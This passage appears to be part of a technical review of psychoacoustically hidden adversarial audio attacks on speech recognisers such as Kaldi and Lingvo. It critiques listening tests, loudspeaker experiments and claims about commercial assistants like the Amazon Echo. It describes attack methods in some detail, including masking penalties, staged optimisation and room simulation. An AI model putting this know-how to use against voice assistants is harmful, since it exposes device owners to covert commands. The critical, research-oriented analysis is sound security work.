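The 2018 tests of the hiding attack did not measure whether people would notice anything odd in a recording they heard on its own. For Kaldi, the closest evidence is a survey that Yuan and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website. They hid commands in songs without using a hearing threshold. In the files meant for direct input to the recogniser, the share of listeners who noticed something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. For versions meant to be played through loudspeakers, the average was 65%.

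These figures are hard to interpret because the published tables have no row for unaltered songs, and people report noise even in clean recordings. Qin and colleagues, who attacked the fully neural recogniser Lingvo, measured how often this happens. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk users, removed three who failed questions with obvious answers, and gave each user 20 tasks from one of three experiments. In the experiment closest to a real attack, users wore headphones, heard one file at a time and said whether it had any background noise. They reported noise in 23% of the masked adversarial files, 19% of the clean files and 66% of the files made with Carlini and Wagner's unmasked attack.

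In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) attacked another fully neural recogniser, and the listening results were much worse for the attacker. They asked 25 colleagues and friends, listening on their own devices, whether single files were clean. The table compares the two studies. "Room-robust" means that the attackers also trained the perturbation to survive simulated room echoes.

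| Study | Attack | Heard noise in altered files | Heard noise in originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Masked | 23% | 19% |
| Qin and colleagues | Unmasked | 66% | 19% |
| Qin and colleagues | Masked, room-robust | 83% | 6% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Masked | 64% | 18% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Unmasked | 86% | 18% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Masked, room-robust | 94% | 18% |

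(For Ettenhofer and colleagues, the figures are the share of answers that did not call the file clean.)

Part of the gap between 23% and 64% may come from the instructions. Ettenhofer and colleagues told listeners to look for "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", while Qin and colleagues did not explain the purpose of their study. The perturbations also differed. Ettenhofer and colleagues treated some maskers as noise, which allows a louder perturbation than treating them all as tones, and their masked files had an average SNR of only 7 decibels.

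The other files in a test can also affect how noisy a file sounds. Users heard noise in 6% of the clean files in the room-robust experiment, down from 19% in the first experiment. Qin and colleagues think that clean files sound cleaner next to obviously noisy ones. If so, the noisier unmasked files in the first experiment may also have made the masked files sound cleaner, and the 23% figure for masked files might be too low for someone who hears one on its own.

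A listener who hears noise may still not suspect an attack. Of the people who heard the playback versions of the CommanderSong files, 40% blamed the loudspeaker or thought the audio sounded like a radio, and only 2% thought the noise came from the song. Similarly, in *SirenAttack* (2019), a study of short spoken commands, 49% of listeners found the altered files at least a little noisy, but only 7% attributed the noise to the files themselves. An attack that fails a strict listening test could therefore still go unnoticed on a cheap radio at home.

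What counts as odd also depends on the setting. A song would be suspicious on a call to a bank but normal on the radio. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacker only needs a recording that a trained person would accept as normal for the application. They studied systems that identify speakers by voice, such as those banks use. After hearing six labelled examples, 119 Mechanical Turk users rated 30 recordings as normal or abnormal. The users called commands hidden in songs abnormal 94% of the time, but they also called 46% of the noisy genuine recordings abnormal, so an alert listener would raise many false alarms.

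### Telling the altered file from the original

For their second listening test, Schönherr and colleagues used MUSHRA, a method in which people rate several versions of a sound from 0 to 100 against a known original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and an "anchor" of deliberately poor quality. Thirty people rated three recordings each of speech, music and birds, again over headphones in a soundproof room. The researchers excluded three participants who did not reliably recognise the hidden original or the anchor.

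The remaining 27 listeners gave the hidden original 100 points in almost every case and usually rated the altered versions lower, so they could generally hear a difference. Only one bird recording came close to the original's score, with ratings often above 80. Schönherr and colleagues correctly point out that a victim would not have the original to compare, so the test cannot show what a victim would notice.

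The standard anchor in a MUSHRA test is a copy of the original with the high frequencies removed, which gives different studies a common low point on the scale. Schönherr and colleagues instead used audio from the attack without hearing thresholds. Listeners rated it significantly lower than the masked versions, so masking clearly helps, but the scores are not comparable with those of other MUSHRA tests. The choice is also slightly circular, because the rules excluded anyone who rated the anchor above 90 too often, and with this anchor those are the people who did not mind, or did not hear, the unmasked noise. Only three people were excluded, so this can't have changed the result much.

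The choice of recordings is a bigger limitation. Attacks on each one had to succeed within 500 steps at every setting, including λ = 0, where most of the music attacks in the main experiment failed. The nine recordings were probably easy to attack, so harder ones might need more noise.

Qin and colleagues used a more direct test. They played the original and the altered file and asked which one sounded more natural. Users chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Psychologists convert such percentages into a sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that each file gives the listener an impression of noisiness, which varies from one hearing to the next by the same amount for both files. Then d′ is the distance between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations. For a choice between two files,

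d′ = √2 · z(p)

where p is the share of correct answers and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The factor √2 is there because the difference between two varying impressions varies more than either impression does. For p = 0.66, z is 0.41 and d′ is 0.58. An altered file would then seem noisier than the average original on 72% of hearings, instead of 50%. The difference is audible, but a listener would often get it wrong.

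Users chose the original over Carlini and Wagner's unmasked files 82% of the time (d′ = 1.29), and over masked files that were also designed to withstand room echoes 89% of the time (d′ = 1.73).

d′ also allows a rough comparison with the experiment in which users heard a single file, where it is z(share of altered files called noisy) − z(share of clean files called noisy). In that experiment, d′ is 1.29 for the unmasked attack, the same as in the paired test, but only 0.14 for the masked one. Hearing the original thus seems to make little difference when the noise is obvious, and much more when masking has turned it into a slight change in the sound. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments and answered different questions.

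In their third experiment, Qin and colleagues asked users whether two files were identical. Users said yes for 76% of the pairs with a masked adversarial file, 24% of the pairs with an unmasked one, and 85% of the pairs that were identical. They could replay the files, and they became about 3% better at spotting altered ones over the course of the study.

Ettenhofer and colleagues again found a larger difference. Their listeners called only 44% of the masked pairs identical, compared with 90% of true duplicates, and chose the original 80% of the time. They therefore heard a difference in more than half the masked pairs, though the paper describes 44% as a good score for imperceptibility. Each percentage comes from about 50 answers. The online player also showed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given listeners a visual clue. Listeners chose the original 80% of the time for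 the unmasked attack too, even though they never called those pairs identical. Some apparently heard the difference but mistook the altered file for the original.

Masking helped in studies that compared masked with unmasked perturbations. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020), 30 people compared the two in 20 pairs of files, and the masked perturbations were harder to hear despite having more energy. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners gave the masked attack an average rank of 1.18, where 1 is best, and the unmasked one 2.58, although the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech.

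### The 355-person test

Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the largest listening test of attacks on Kaldi, with 355 Mechanical Turk users, to find out whether their hardened recogniser forces attackers to make audible changes. It was another MUSHRA test, with two recordings each of speech, music and birds. Users heard each recording in six forms: the original, an anchor, three attacks on versions of the hardened recogniser and one hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi. The anchor combined the noise from the three attacks on the hardened recogniser, and its segmental SNR was at least 6 decibels lower than that of any attack.

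The version people heard explained 82% of the variation in their ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birds. These figures cover all six versions together, including an untouched original and a deliberately bad anchor, so the effect would be large even if the hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi sounded perfect. People heard large differences in quality across the six versions, but these figures don't measure how audible the hidden attack was.

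The choice of recordings also favoured the attacker. Eisenhofer and colleagues used only recordings on which the attacks on all four recognisers had succeeded, then picked those where the attack on the most strongly hardened recogniser had added the least noise. The hiding attack had rarely worked on music or birdsong in their main experiment, so the examples of both that listeners heard may have been unusual.

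### The right test for faint noise

MUSHRA is not well suited to attacks that are meant to be inaudible. The International Telecommunication Union recommends it for audio of intermediate quality, where listeners can easily hear the flaws and the researcher wants to measure how bad they are. An obviously poor anchor and several noisy versions can take up most of the scale, leaving little room for fine differences near the top.

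The International Telecommunication Union has a separate recommendation, BS.1116, for testing small impairments. The listener hears the known original and two unlabelled sounds, one the altered file and the other a second copy of the original, and grades both unlabelled sounds from 5 (imperceptible) down to 1 (very annoying). The method uses experienced listeners, who are first trained to recognise the kind of fault they are listening for. If even they grade the altered file no lower than the copy, the perturbation is probably inaudible to most people.

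BS.1116 would be a good test of whether listeners can tell a Kaldi attack from the original, but it would be too strict for judging whether a radio listener would notice anything odd. A better test for that would be something like Qin and colleagues' single-file experiment, with unaltered recordings as controls and ideally no obviously noisy files in the same session.

### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

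Qin and colleagues report that the difference in reported noise between masked files (23%) and clean files (19%) is not statistically significant. Chance could easily produce such a gap, but masked files may still sound noisier than clean ones. If about 26 users took part and their answers were divided evenly among the clean, masked and unmasked files, each percentage comes from about 170 answers. A rough 95% interval for the difference then runs from 5 percentage points fewer reports of noise for the masked files to 13 points more. The true interval is probably wider, because answers from the same person are not independent. If 13 more listeners in every hundred noticed noise, that could matter to an attacker who broadcasts a song to thousands.

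To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. Suppose an attacker could accept 5 more reports of noise per hundred listeners. The interval above extends well beyond 5, so the experiment would not establish equivalence, even though it found no significant difference.

Schönherr and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their transcription test, where a t-test at the 1% level found no significant difference between original and altered recordings. They write that the t-test checked whether both had the same mean and variance, but a t-test compares only means. The observed difference was only about one extra error in 5,000 words, so the conclusion may well be right. Without a confidence interval, though, readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

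*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a study of attacks that make recognisers transcribe speech wrongly, shows how misleading it can be to treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Its 61 listeners transcribed 98% of the unaltered recordings correctly but only 90% of the altered ones. The p-value was 0.024, and because the researchers had set the significance threshold at 0.01, they called the difference not significant and concluded that the alterations did not impede human comprehension. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the same data would have counted as evidence that the alterations make speech harder to understand. A stricter threshold guards against false discoveries but makes it easier to miss a real difference.

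### Listeners recruited online

Travers and colleagues object to using Mechanical Turk to show that a perturbation is imperceptible, because researchers cannot control the volume, headphones, background noise or listener's hearing. They noticed that volume and concentration affected what they themselves could hear. They recommend a soundproof room and controlled headphones for claims about imperceptibility, but consider online tests adequate for judging plausibility.

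Poor equipment and inattention usually make faint noise harder to hear, so they could explain why online listeners miss a perturbation, but not why they hear one. The 66% in Qin and colleagues' paired test is therefore good evidence that the masked files sound different from the originals, and careful listeners in a laboratory might have scored higher. The 23% in the single-file test is weaker evidence that people notice nothing.

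Online tests can also detect large differences. In *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021), 100 Mechanical Turk users compared audio from an attack based on a model of hearing with audio from Carlini and Wagner's attack. In each of the ten pairs, at least 83% found Carlini and Wagner's noisier. The median user finished the test in 3.6 minutes, or about 22 seconds per pair, which leaves little time to replay faint details.

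The people an attacker wants to fool use ordinary equipment in ordinary rooms and are not listening for noise. A casual online listener with cheap headphones may therefore represent them better than someone in a soundproof room, but only for testing what people would notice in everyday life.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the most careful recent test, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that remove background noise from speech, rather than speech recognisers, and made them output gibberish. Earlier listening tests had shown that people could hear masked perturbations, so the team lowered all the hearing thresholds by 12 decibels. They also clipped the perturbation to these thresholds after each step. This limit was stricter than the one used to hide commands in the attack on Kaldi, but the task was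 easier because the attack did not have to produce a particular sentence.

In an ABX test, fifteen audio and multimedia researchers heard an original, its altered version and a third sound, X, and had to say which of the first two X matched. They were right 59% of the time on average over 12 pairs of five-second clips, with large differences between people and between clips.

Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that the noise is generally imperceptible, because 59% was not significantly above 50%. They acknowledge that a less conservative test might lead to a different conclusion. For example, treating all 180 answers as independent would give a p-value below 0.01, but that would be too generous because everyone heard the same clips and a single easy clip could raise everybody's score. Their own method allows for this and gives a lower bound of 47.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing,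 though also with a real ability to hear the noise.

ABX is a harder task than Qin and colleagues' paired test, so the lower score of 59%, against 66%, does not by itself show that the perturbations were harder to hear. In a simple model of ABX, the listener judges which of the first two sounds is noisier, then judges X separately, and answers correctly if both judgements are right or both are wrong. A listener with a d′ of 0.58, which corresponds to 66% in the paired test, would score about 54% on ABX, and a score of 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. The experts may therefore have been more sensitive to the quieter perturbations than the Mechanical Turk users were to the louder ones, although 15 people are too few to be sure.

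When Schwarzer and colleagues simulated playback in a room, they had to relax the limit to 6 decibels below the thresholds and could hear slight crackling. Protopopov (2026) got a similar result with a fully neural recogniser in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. Giving more weight to masking made the attack harder to hear, but it still sounded like noise in the recording. Protopopov does not describe a formal listening test.

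*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on fooling detectors of artificially generated singing, describes a test with 20 listeners who had a background in music. They heard 150 clips over loudspeakers and 150 over headphones. They judged some clips alone, which tests whether people notice an alteration, and others beside the original, which tests whether they can tell the two apart. However, labels showed which clip in each pair was altered. Listeners who know this may imagine a difference, so the labelled pairs cannot measure how well they would do by ear alone.

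## Tests through loudspeakers and evidence about commercial products

A command hidden in a song on the radio has to travel from a loudspeaker, across a room and into a microphone, which is enough to make an attack designed for direct input fail. The masked files that Qin and colleagues made worked every time when fed straight into their recogniser, but none worked after software added the echoes of a simulated room.

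### What playback does to a recording

The microphone picks up the direct sound first, then copies that have bounced off walls and furniture, most of them later and weaker. An impulse response describes this pattern. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. If x is the file and h the impulse response, the recording is

x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m), summed over m

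so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of current and earlier samples of the file. Engineers call this operation convolution. They also measure a room's reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels.

Kaldi starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so an echo that arrives 50 milliseconds late carries the perturbation for one frame into later frames, where the attacker needs a different one. Earlier echoes overlap with the direct sound and change its balance of frequencies. If a reflection travels 86 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives 2.5 milliseconds later. At half the amplitude of the direct sound, it raises the level of a steady sound by 3.5 decibels at 1,200 hertz, where the two are in step, and lowers it by 6.0 decibels at 1,000 hertz, where they are out of step. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies are raised or lowered.

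The loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the room adds background noise. The recording also starts at an arbitrary moment, so Kaldi's frames no longer begin at the samples the attacker planned for.

### Optimising over many simulated rooms

An attacker who knew the exact impulse response could include it in the calculation like any other processing step, but it is almost impossible to know without access to the room. In *Imperio*, Schönherr and colleagues therefore looked for a recording that works on average over many rooms:

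maximise E[P(target sentence | x′ ∗ h)]

Here x′ is the altered recording, ∗ is convolution, and E is the average over impulse responses h drawn at random. The approach comes from image recognition, where Athalye and colleagues used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

The software simulates box-shaped rooms of random size and reverberation time, with the loudspeaker and microphone at random positions. It improves the recording for one room with a few steps of gradient descent, then moves on to another. The optimisation ends when the recording passes a test in just one separate simulated room, which is a fairly weak check. Qin and colleagues instead required success in a set of random rooms.

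Schönherr and colleagues tried impulse responses of 512, 1,024 and 8,192 samples, which last 32, 64 and 512 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, sound falls by only about 5 decibels in 32 milliseconds, so the shortest response cuts off the echo while it is still strong. The longest response covers nearly all of the echo but takes four times as long to compute.

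### How often the attack worked on Kaldi

The main tests took place in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable acoustics, with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. Schönherr and colleagues made 20 altered speech files for each condition and removed any that exceeded the largest value a sound file can hold. They played each remaining file five times and counted it as successful only if Kaldi transcribed it with a word error rate of 0%.

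| Reverberation time | Hearing thresholds | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | No | 42.2% (5 of 20) | 34.9% (5 of 20) | 33.3% (2 of 20) |
| 0.51 s | No | 68.9% (1 of 20) | 56.4% (2 of 20) | 42.0% (2 of 20) |
| 0.65 s | No | 91.6% (0 of 20) | 88.0% (0 of 20) | 68.7% (2 of 20) |
| 0.42 s | Yes | 70.0% (0 of 20) | 62.7% (0 of 20) | 69.6% (2 of 20) |

The table gives the WER, with the number of successful files in brackets. With the longest simulated response, using hearing thresholds roughly doubled the WER, from 33.3% to 69.6%, but two files succeeded either way. With the shorter responses, five files succeeded without hearing thresholds and none with them.

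Two successes show that a masked command can reach Kaldi through the air, but they are too few to establish how often this happens. If the files were a random sample, two successes in 20 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 32%. Schönherr and colleagues also do not state whether a successful file worked on all five plays or only one. If one was enough, two successes could mean two correct transcripts in up to 100 plays. The researchers argue that the success rate matters little to an attacker, who can make many files and keep the most reliable ones.

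Making the attack work through loudspeakers adds a lot of noise. With hearing thresholds, the average segmental SNR was 5.5 decibels for the longest response and 11.5 for the shortest, which never succeeded. Schönherr and colleagues did not test these files on listeners, so nobody knows whether the two masked files that worked would have sounded normal.

Speech was the best carrier. With the shortest response and no hearing thresholds, five of 20 speech files succeeded, one of 20 music files did, and no birdsong files did. This agrees with the 2021 re-run but contradicts the team's 2018 advice to hide commands in music or birdsong.

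Schönherr and colleagues also tried restricting the simulation to rooms like the laboratory. They conclude that the generic attack, which uses no knowledge of the room, clearly outperforms this adapted one. For speech, the generic attack did have a lower average WER (42% against 65%), but both versions had the same number of exact successes, six of 60 files across speech, music and birdsong.

### Distance, other rooms and blocked paths

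The WER generally rose as the team moved the microphone from 1 to 6 metres away. Beyond about 2 metres, it rose more slowly for masked files and fell for unmasked ones. The team then tested the attack in three other rooms, using the longest simulated response. They do not mention hearing thresholds for these tests, so the files were probably unmasked.

| Room | Floor area | Reverberation time | Clear path | Blocked path |
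|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0% (2 of 20) | 71.3% (0 of 20) |
| Meeting room | 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3% (1 of 20) | 62.0% (0 of 20) |
| Office | 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0% (1 of 20) | 82.7% (1 of 20) |

To block the path to the microphone, the researchers put the loudspeaker under a table or, for the office, outside the room with the door open. Only one of 60 files then succeeded. It was played from outside the office, which might be the most useful setup for an attacker.

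In the laboratory, longer reverberation made the attack harder, but the lecture room had both the longest reverberation and the lowest WER. The loudspeaker was 2.9 metres from the microphone there, compared with 3.7 metres in the office, and echoes in a large room tend to arrive later and weaker. Reverberation time alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will work.

### CommanderSong's higher scores

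Yuan and colleagues played their CommanderSong files to Kaldi in 2018. They used three loudspeakers in a large meeting room and recorded the songs on an iPhone 1.5 metres away. To make the commands more robust, they added random noise during the optimisation instead of simulating rooms. They report success rates of 60% to 96%.

As in the direct-input tests, these rates are percentages of correct words, so at a score of 90% Kaldi missed one word in ten on average. The perturbation was also very strong, with about 70% as much energy as the music at SNRs of 1.3 and 1.7 decibels. The files in *Imperio* had to pass a stricter test, and only some of them used hearing thresholds, so the difference in success rates does not show that CommanderSong's method is better.

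### Loudspeaker tests on other recognisers

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked DeepSpeech by combining masking with simulated rooms. They played the results in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs nearly all reflections. This tests whether the attack survives the loudspeaker, the microphone and some noise, but hardly whether it survives echoes. Schönherr and colleagues go further and call this setup equivalent to direct input.

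In one test, two loudspeakers stood 15 centimetres from the microphone, one playing the original audio and the other the perturbation. DeepSpeech, helped by a language model, output the exact target in three of four trials. The average WER for the four trials is given as 0.5. If the target was "open the door", as in the direct-input tests, this cannot be a percentage, because the one imperfect trial would have a WER of 2%, and a single wrong word out of three already makes 33%. The figures may be counts of wrong words. If so, the average of 3 to 4 for a single loudspeaker at moderate volume, which would be nearly perfect as a percentage, is a poor result.

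Szurley and Kolter base their claim that their attacks are "virtually imperceptible" on PESQ scores for direct-input files, not on listening tests or on sound from the loudspeaker.

Protopopov tested Wav2Vec2, another fully neural recogniser, in March 2026 with a small portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone. Each altered file had to work in more than 700 simulated rooms before it was ready. Protopopov played one file ten times for each condition:

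| Simulated effects | Success, no masking penalty | Success, with masking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 40% |
| All except loudspeaker and microphone response | 0% | 20% |
| All except random time shifts | 0% | 10% |
| All except the room | 0% | 0% |

The attack never worked without room simulation, and it worked less often when the software left out either of the other two effects. With so few plays, it is uncertain which of those two matters more.

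Extra optimisation is a simpler explanation for the masked file's greater reliability than masking itself, which restricts where the perturbation can go. The software raised the weight of the masking penalty only after the file had worked in every simulated room, so the masked file had passed this test repeatedly. With all effects included, it took 11.5 hours to make, compared with one hour for the unmasked file. Even then, the penalty had reached only 15% of its planned weight.

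Ettenhofer and colleagues found a much larger gap between simulation and reality. Their masked, room-robust files had an average WER of 26% in simulated conditions. In a small office, with the loudspeaker only 50 centimetres from the microphone, the WER was 97%, and no file produced the exact target. They suspect their simulation left out important effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

Limiting the simulation to reverberation times between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, which probably matched the office, improved the results. For unmasked, room-robust files with the target "Please open the door", the WER fell to 75% and the success rate rose from zero to 8.4%. Two of the 50 files worked all ten times they were played. Knowing something about the room helped here, although it seemed to raise the WER in *Imperio*.

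### Does the masking survive playback?

An attacker calculates the hearing threshold from the file, but a listener hears the sound after the loudspeaker and the room have filtered it. This need not matter, because a filter that weakens a frequency by 6 decibels weakens the recording and the perturbation equally. Qin and colleagues argue from this that keeping the perturbation below the threshold of the clean file has much the same effect as keeping it below the threshold of the sound in the room. The file's threshold is much easier to calculate, because the room's threshold is different for every room.

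Their formula mistakenly multiplies the difference in decibels between the perturbation and the threshold by the room's frequency response. A filter multiplies amplitudes, so its response in decibels should be added instead. If the filter affects the masker and the perturbation equally, it adds the same number of decibels to the perturbation and the threshold, and the difference between them does not change. In that case, the corrected formula supports their argument better than the printed one.

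Often it does not, because a masker and the sound it hides may have different frequencies. Take the earlier example of a 60-decibel tone at 1 kilohertz. Under the ISO model, it hides sounds of up to 33.1 decibels at 1,200 hertz. Suppose the perturbation is exactly at that level, and the reflection that arrives 2.5 milliseconds late now joins the direct sound:

| | In the file | After the reflection |
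|---|---|---|
| Tone at 1,000 Hz | 60.0 dB | 54.0 dB |
| Perturbation at 1,200 Hz | 33.1 dB | 36.6 dB |
| Hearing threshold at 1,200 Hz | 33.1 dB | 26.9 dB |
| Headroom | 0.0 dB | −9.7 dB |

The perturbation is now almost 10 decibels above the threshold. A reflection with a different delay could hide it better, but a listener only has to hear one exposed part to notice something. Small loudspeakers cause a similar problem because they reproduce little bass. A bass note that covered a higher-pitched perturbation in the file may be too weak to cover it in the room.

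The argument also assumes that most of the impulse response fits within one analysis window. If echoes fade smoothly, the 128-millisecond windows of Qin and colleagues hold about 98% of the echoes' energy in a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and 89% in the lecture room, where it is 0.80 seconds. The 576-sample blocks in the attack on Kaldi last 36 milliseconds and hold about 69% even in the less reverberant room. The rest spills into later blocks. Echoes of the recording also spill over and help mask it, but the attacker's calculation includes neither effect.

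Szurley and Kolter played the recording and the perturbation from separate loudspeakers, which further weakens the case that the perturbation is inaudible. People generally hear a sound more easily when it comes from a different direction than the sound masking it.

The equivalence is a reasonable shortcut for designing an attack, but it cannot guarantee that the result is inaudible in a real room. Checking that would require a listening test in the room itself, and none of these studies ran one. In the earlier listening tests, people already heard noise in most of the masked, room-robust files.

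### Attacks on commercial products

Yuan and colleagues tested whether songs made for Kaldi would also work on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company whose models they could not inspect. They fed the songs directly into its transcription service and played them to its voice-typing app on several phones. Both recognised "open the door" and "good night". For "airplane mode on", the transcription service recognised 66% of the words and the app recognised none.

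The app also recognised "open the door" from a YouTube video played within half a metre of the phone, and from a song that the team broadcast to a radio. These tests show that a hidden command can spread through ordinary media and reach a commercial recogniser. However, the app only turned speech into text, so no door opened and no phone setting changed. The team also did not use a hearing threshold to hide the commands in the songs.

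DeepSpeech did not recognise the commands in these songs, so Yuan and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter ten of the songs further until it did. Kaldi still recognised the commands when they fed it the altered files directly. One file can therefore fool two very different recognisers, at least if the attacker has full access to both.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports an average success rate of 52% against Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFLYTEK and Amazon Echo, without sending them any test queries beforehand. The average SNR was 9.65 decibels, so the perturbation had about one ninth of the carrier's energy. *Adversarial Music* (2019) reports that specially made music stopped Amazon's Alexa from detecting its wake word, while ordinary music at the same volume did not. This attack cannot make Alexa obey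 a chosen command.

These experiments show that commercial assistants are vulnerable to adversarial sound, but not that they are vulnerable to psychoacoustic hiding as used against hybrid recognisers, an attack that requires the model's parameters.

### What the Echo firmware shows

The main evidence linking the hiding attack to a household product comes from Schönherr and colleagues (2018), who report that they partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and that the results "indicate" that the device uses Kaldi. Elsewhere in the study they write that Amazon uses "parts of" Kaldi, but they do not describe which parts they found or what these do. Yuan and colleagues, also writing in 2018, knew of no commercial voice-controlled device built on Kaldi, so they built a stand-in from an iPhone and a computer.

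Later accounts were less cautious. *Imperio* describes Kaldi as used in Alexa and cites the 2018 study as evidence. The Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's press release about the research, *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, states that Kaldi is "integrated" in Alexa and that the attacks work "perfectly well over the air". The claim about over-the-air attacks is hard to reconcile with two successes in 20 masked files. According to the same release, the team had not yet tested the attack on commercial assistants.

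Firmware shows only what runs on the device. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an assistant detects its wake word locally, and suggest this as a starting point for an attack. Amazon's servers have traditionally handled the commands that follow, so Kaldi code in an Echo could belong to the wake-word detector and play no part in transcribing sentences. Amazon may also have replaced that code since 2018.

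Even if Amazon did use Kaldi for whole sentences, an attacker would still need Amazon's trained network or a close copy, because two companies can use Kaldi to build recognisers with entirely different parameters. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reconstruct a model by querying it, but they did not try this on Alexa. The firmware evidence makes an attack on the Echo of that period more plausible but does not show that one would have worked.

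### Incidents outside the laboratory

The only real incident that Schönherr and colleagues mention involved ordinary, audible speech. Citing a *Wired* article, they note that Amazon devices reacted in 2017 to purchase commands spoken in television commercials. The incident shows that broadcast sound can trigger many assistants at once, but not that anyone has hidden a command in it.

None of the studies discussed here cites a case of someone using a psychoacoustically hidden command against a real victim. That is weak evidence that such an attack has never happened, because a successful one would be hard to recognise. The owner might find an unexpected purchase or an unlocked door, and the command in the assistant's history might look like an ordinary recognition error.

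## The same idea tested on fully neural recognisers

Most new recognisers are fully neural, so the results on Kaldi would matter less if psychoacoustic hiding worked only on hybrids. Qin and colleagues ran the main test, an attack on Lingvo. One part of Lingvo's network, the encoder, turns the sound into a series of vectors, and another, the decoder, turns the vectors into text. Attention determines which part of the recording the decoder uses for each piece of text.

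### A penalty for audible noise

The attack minimises a single number:

loss = L_net + α · L_mask

L_net is the cross-entropy for the target sentence, which is low when Lingvo considers that sentence probable. L_mask measures how far the perturbation exceeds the hearing threshold, and α sets how much that matters. In the notation used for Kaldi,

L_mask = (1 / B) · Σ max(0, D(k) − H(k))

where D and H are again the levels of the perturbation and the hearing threshold, and the sum runs over the B frequency bins of one window. A function of this shape, flat at zero and then rising, is called a hinge.

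This is φ, the audibility score for the Kaldi attack, with the sign corrected and calculated for one window at a time. Schönherr and colleagues calculated φ after the attack, whereas Qin and colleagues minimise it, so a low value would be even weaker evidence of what people hear than it was for Kaldi.

Suppose a window has just two bins:

| Bin | Hearing threshold | Perturbation | Excess in decibels | Excess in power |
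|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 60 dB | 63 dB | 3 | 995,000 |
| Quiet | 30 dB | 40 dB | 10 | 9,000 |

The average excess is 6.5 decibels. With α at its starting value of 0.05, the penalty adds 0.325 to the loss, and the quiet bin accounts for about three quarters of that.

Qin and colleagues' software, however, compares powers instead of decibels, as in the last column, because the logarithm in the decibel formula can make the gradients unstable. The loud bin then accounts for 99% of the penalty. Both versions of the penalty reach zero only when no noise exceeds the threshold. But if some excess has to remain, the power version is more likely to leave it in quiet bins, even where it exceeds the threshold by more decibels.

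### Two stages

Minimising both terms from the start worked poorly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the hearing threshold while also fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore leave out the hearing-threshold term for the first 1,000 steps and only limit the perturbation's largest sample value. They tighten this limit whenever a check shows that Lingvo outputs the target.

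For the next 4,000 steps, the attack drops that limit and adds the masking penalty, weighted by α. Every 20 steps, it raises α by 20% if Lingvo still outputs the target, and every 50 steps, it lowers α by 20% if Lingvo does not.

### 1,000 out of 1,000

Qin and colleagues took 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech and gave each a target sentence of roughly the same length from elsewhere in the collection. When fed the altered files directly, Lingvo output all 1,000 target sentences without an error. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings perfectly, with a WER of 4.47%. Lingvo was a good recogniser, but it was more reliable on the attacker's sentences than on ordinary speech because the attack had optimised each file to produce its target.

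Carlini and Wagner's unmasked attack also succeeded every time on a sample of 100 of these recordings, so masking did not lower the success rate. On Kaldi, masking had raised the WER from about 2% to 36%, even with forced alignment and a tolerance of 20 decibels. But the attack on Lingvo only penalises noise above the hearing threshold, so it can add audible noise when a sentence needs it and still count as a success. Qin and colleagues do not report how much noise remained above the threshold, and their listeners could often tell the altered file from the original.

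Masking did lower the success rate once the files also had to work despite echoes. In simulated rooms not used to optimise the attack, unmasked files produced the exact target 63% of the time. Qin and colleagues could make 81% of such files less audible without losing their robustness, and the masked versions worked about half the time.

### How the two attacks differ

| | Attack on Kaldi | Attack on Lingvo |
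|---|---|---|
| Target | One hidden Markov state for each frame | The text of the sentence |
| Timing | Fixed by forced alignment before the first step | Free to shift during the attack |
| From scores to words | A separate search through a decoding graph | The decoder of the same network |
| Use of the hearing threshold | Scales the gradient in each bin | Adds a penalty to the loss |
| A bin far above the threshold | Stops changing | Receives a push back down |
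| What tends to give way in hard cases | The transcription | The hearing threshold |

Only the first three differences come from the recognisers. On Kaldi, the attacker has to guess a good timing, and the search may still produce a result that does not match the network's scores. On Lingvo, the loss covers the whole sentence, so neither problem arises in the same form.

The other three are the attacker's choices. An attacker could add a penalty to the Kaldi attack or scale the gradient on a fully neural network. In their attack on denoising networks, Schwarzer and colleagues clipped the perturbation after every step and found that this worked better than a method related to Qin and colleagues' adaptive penalty.

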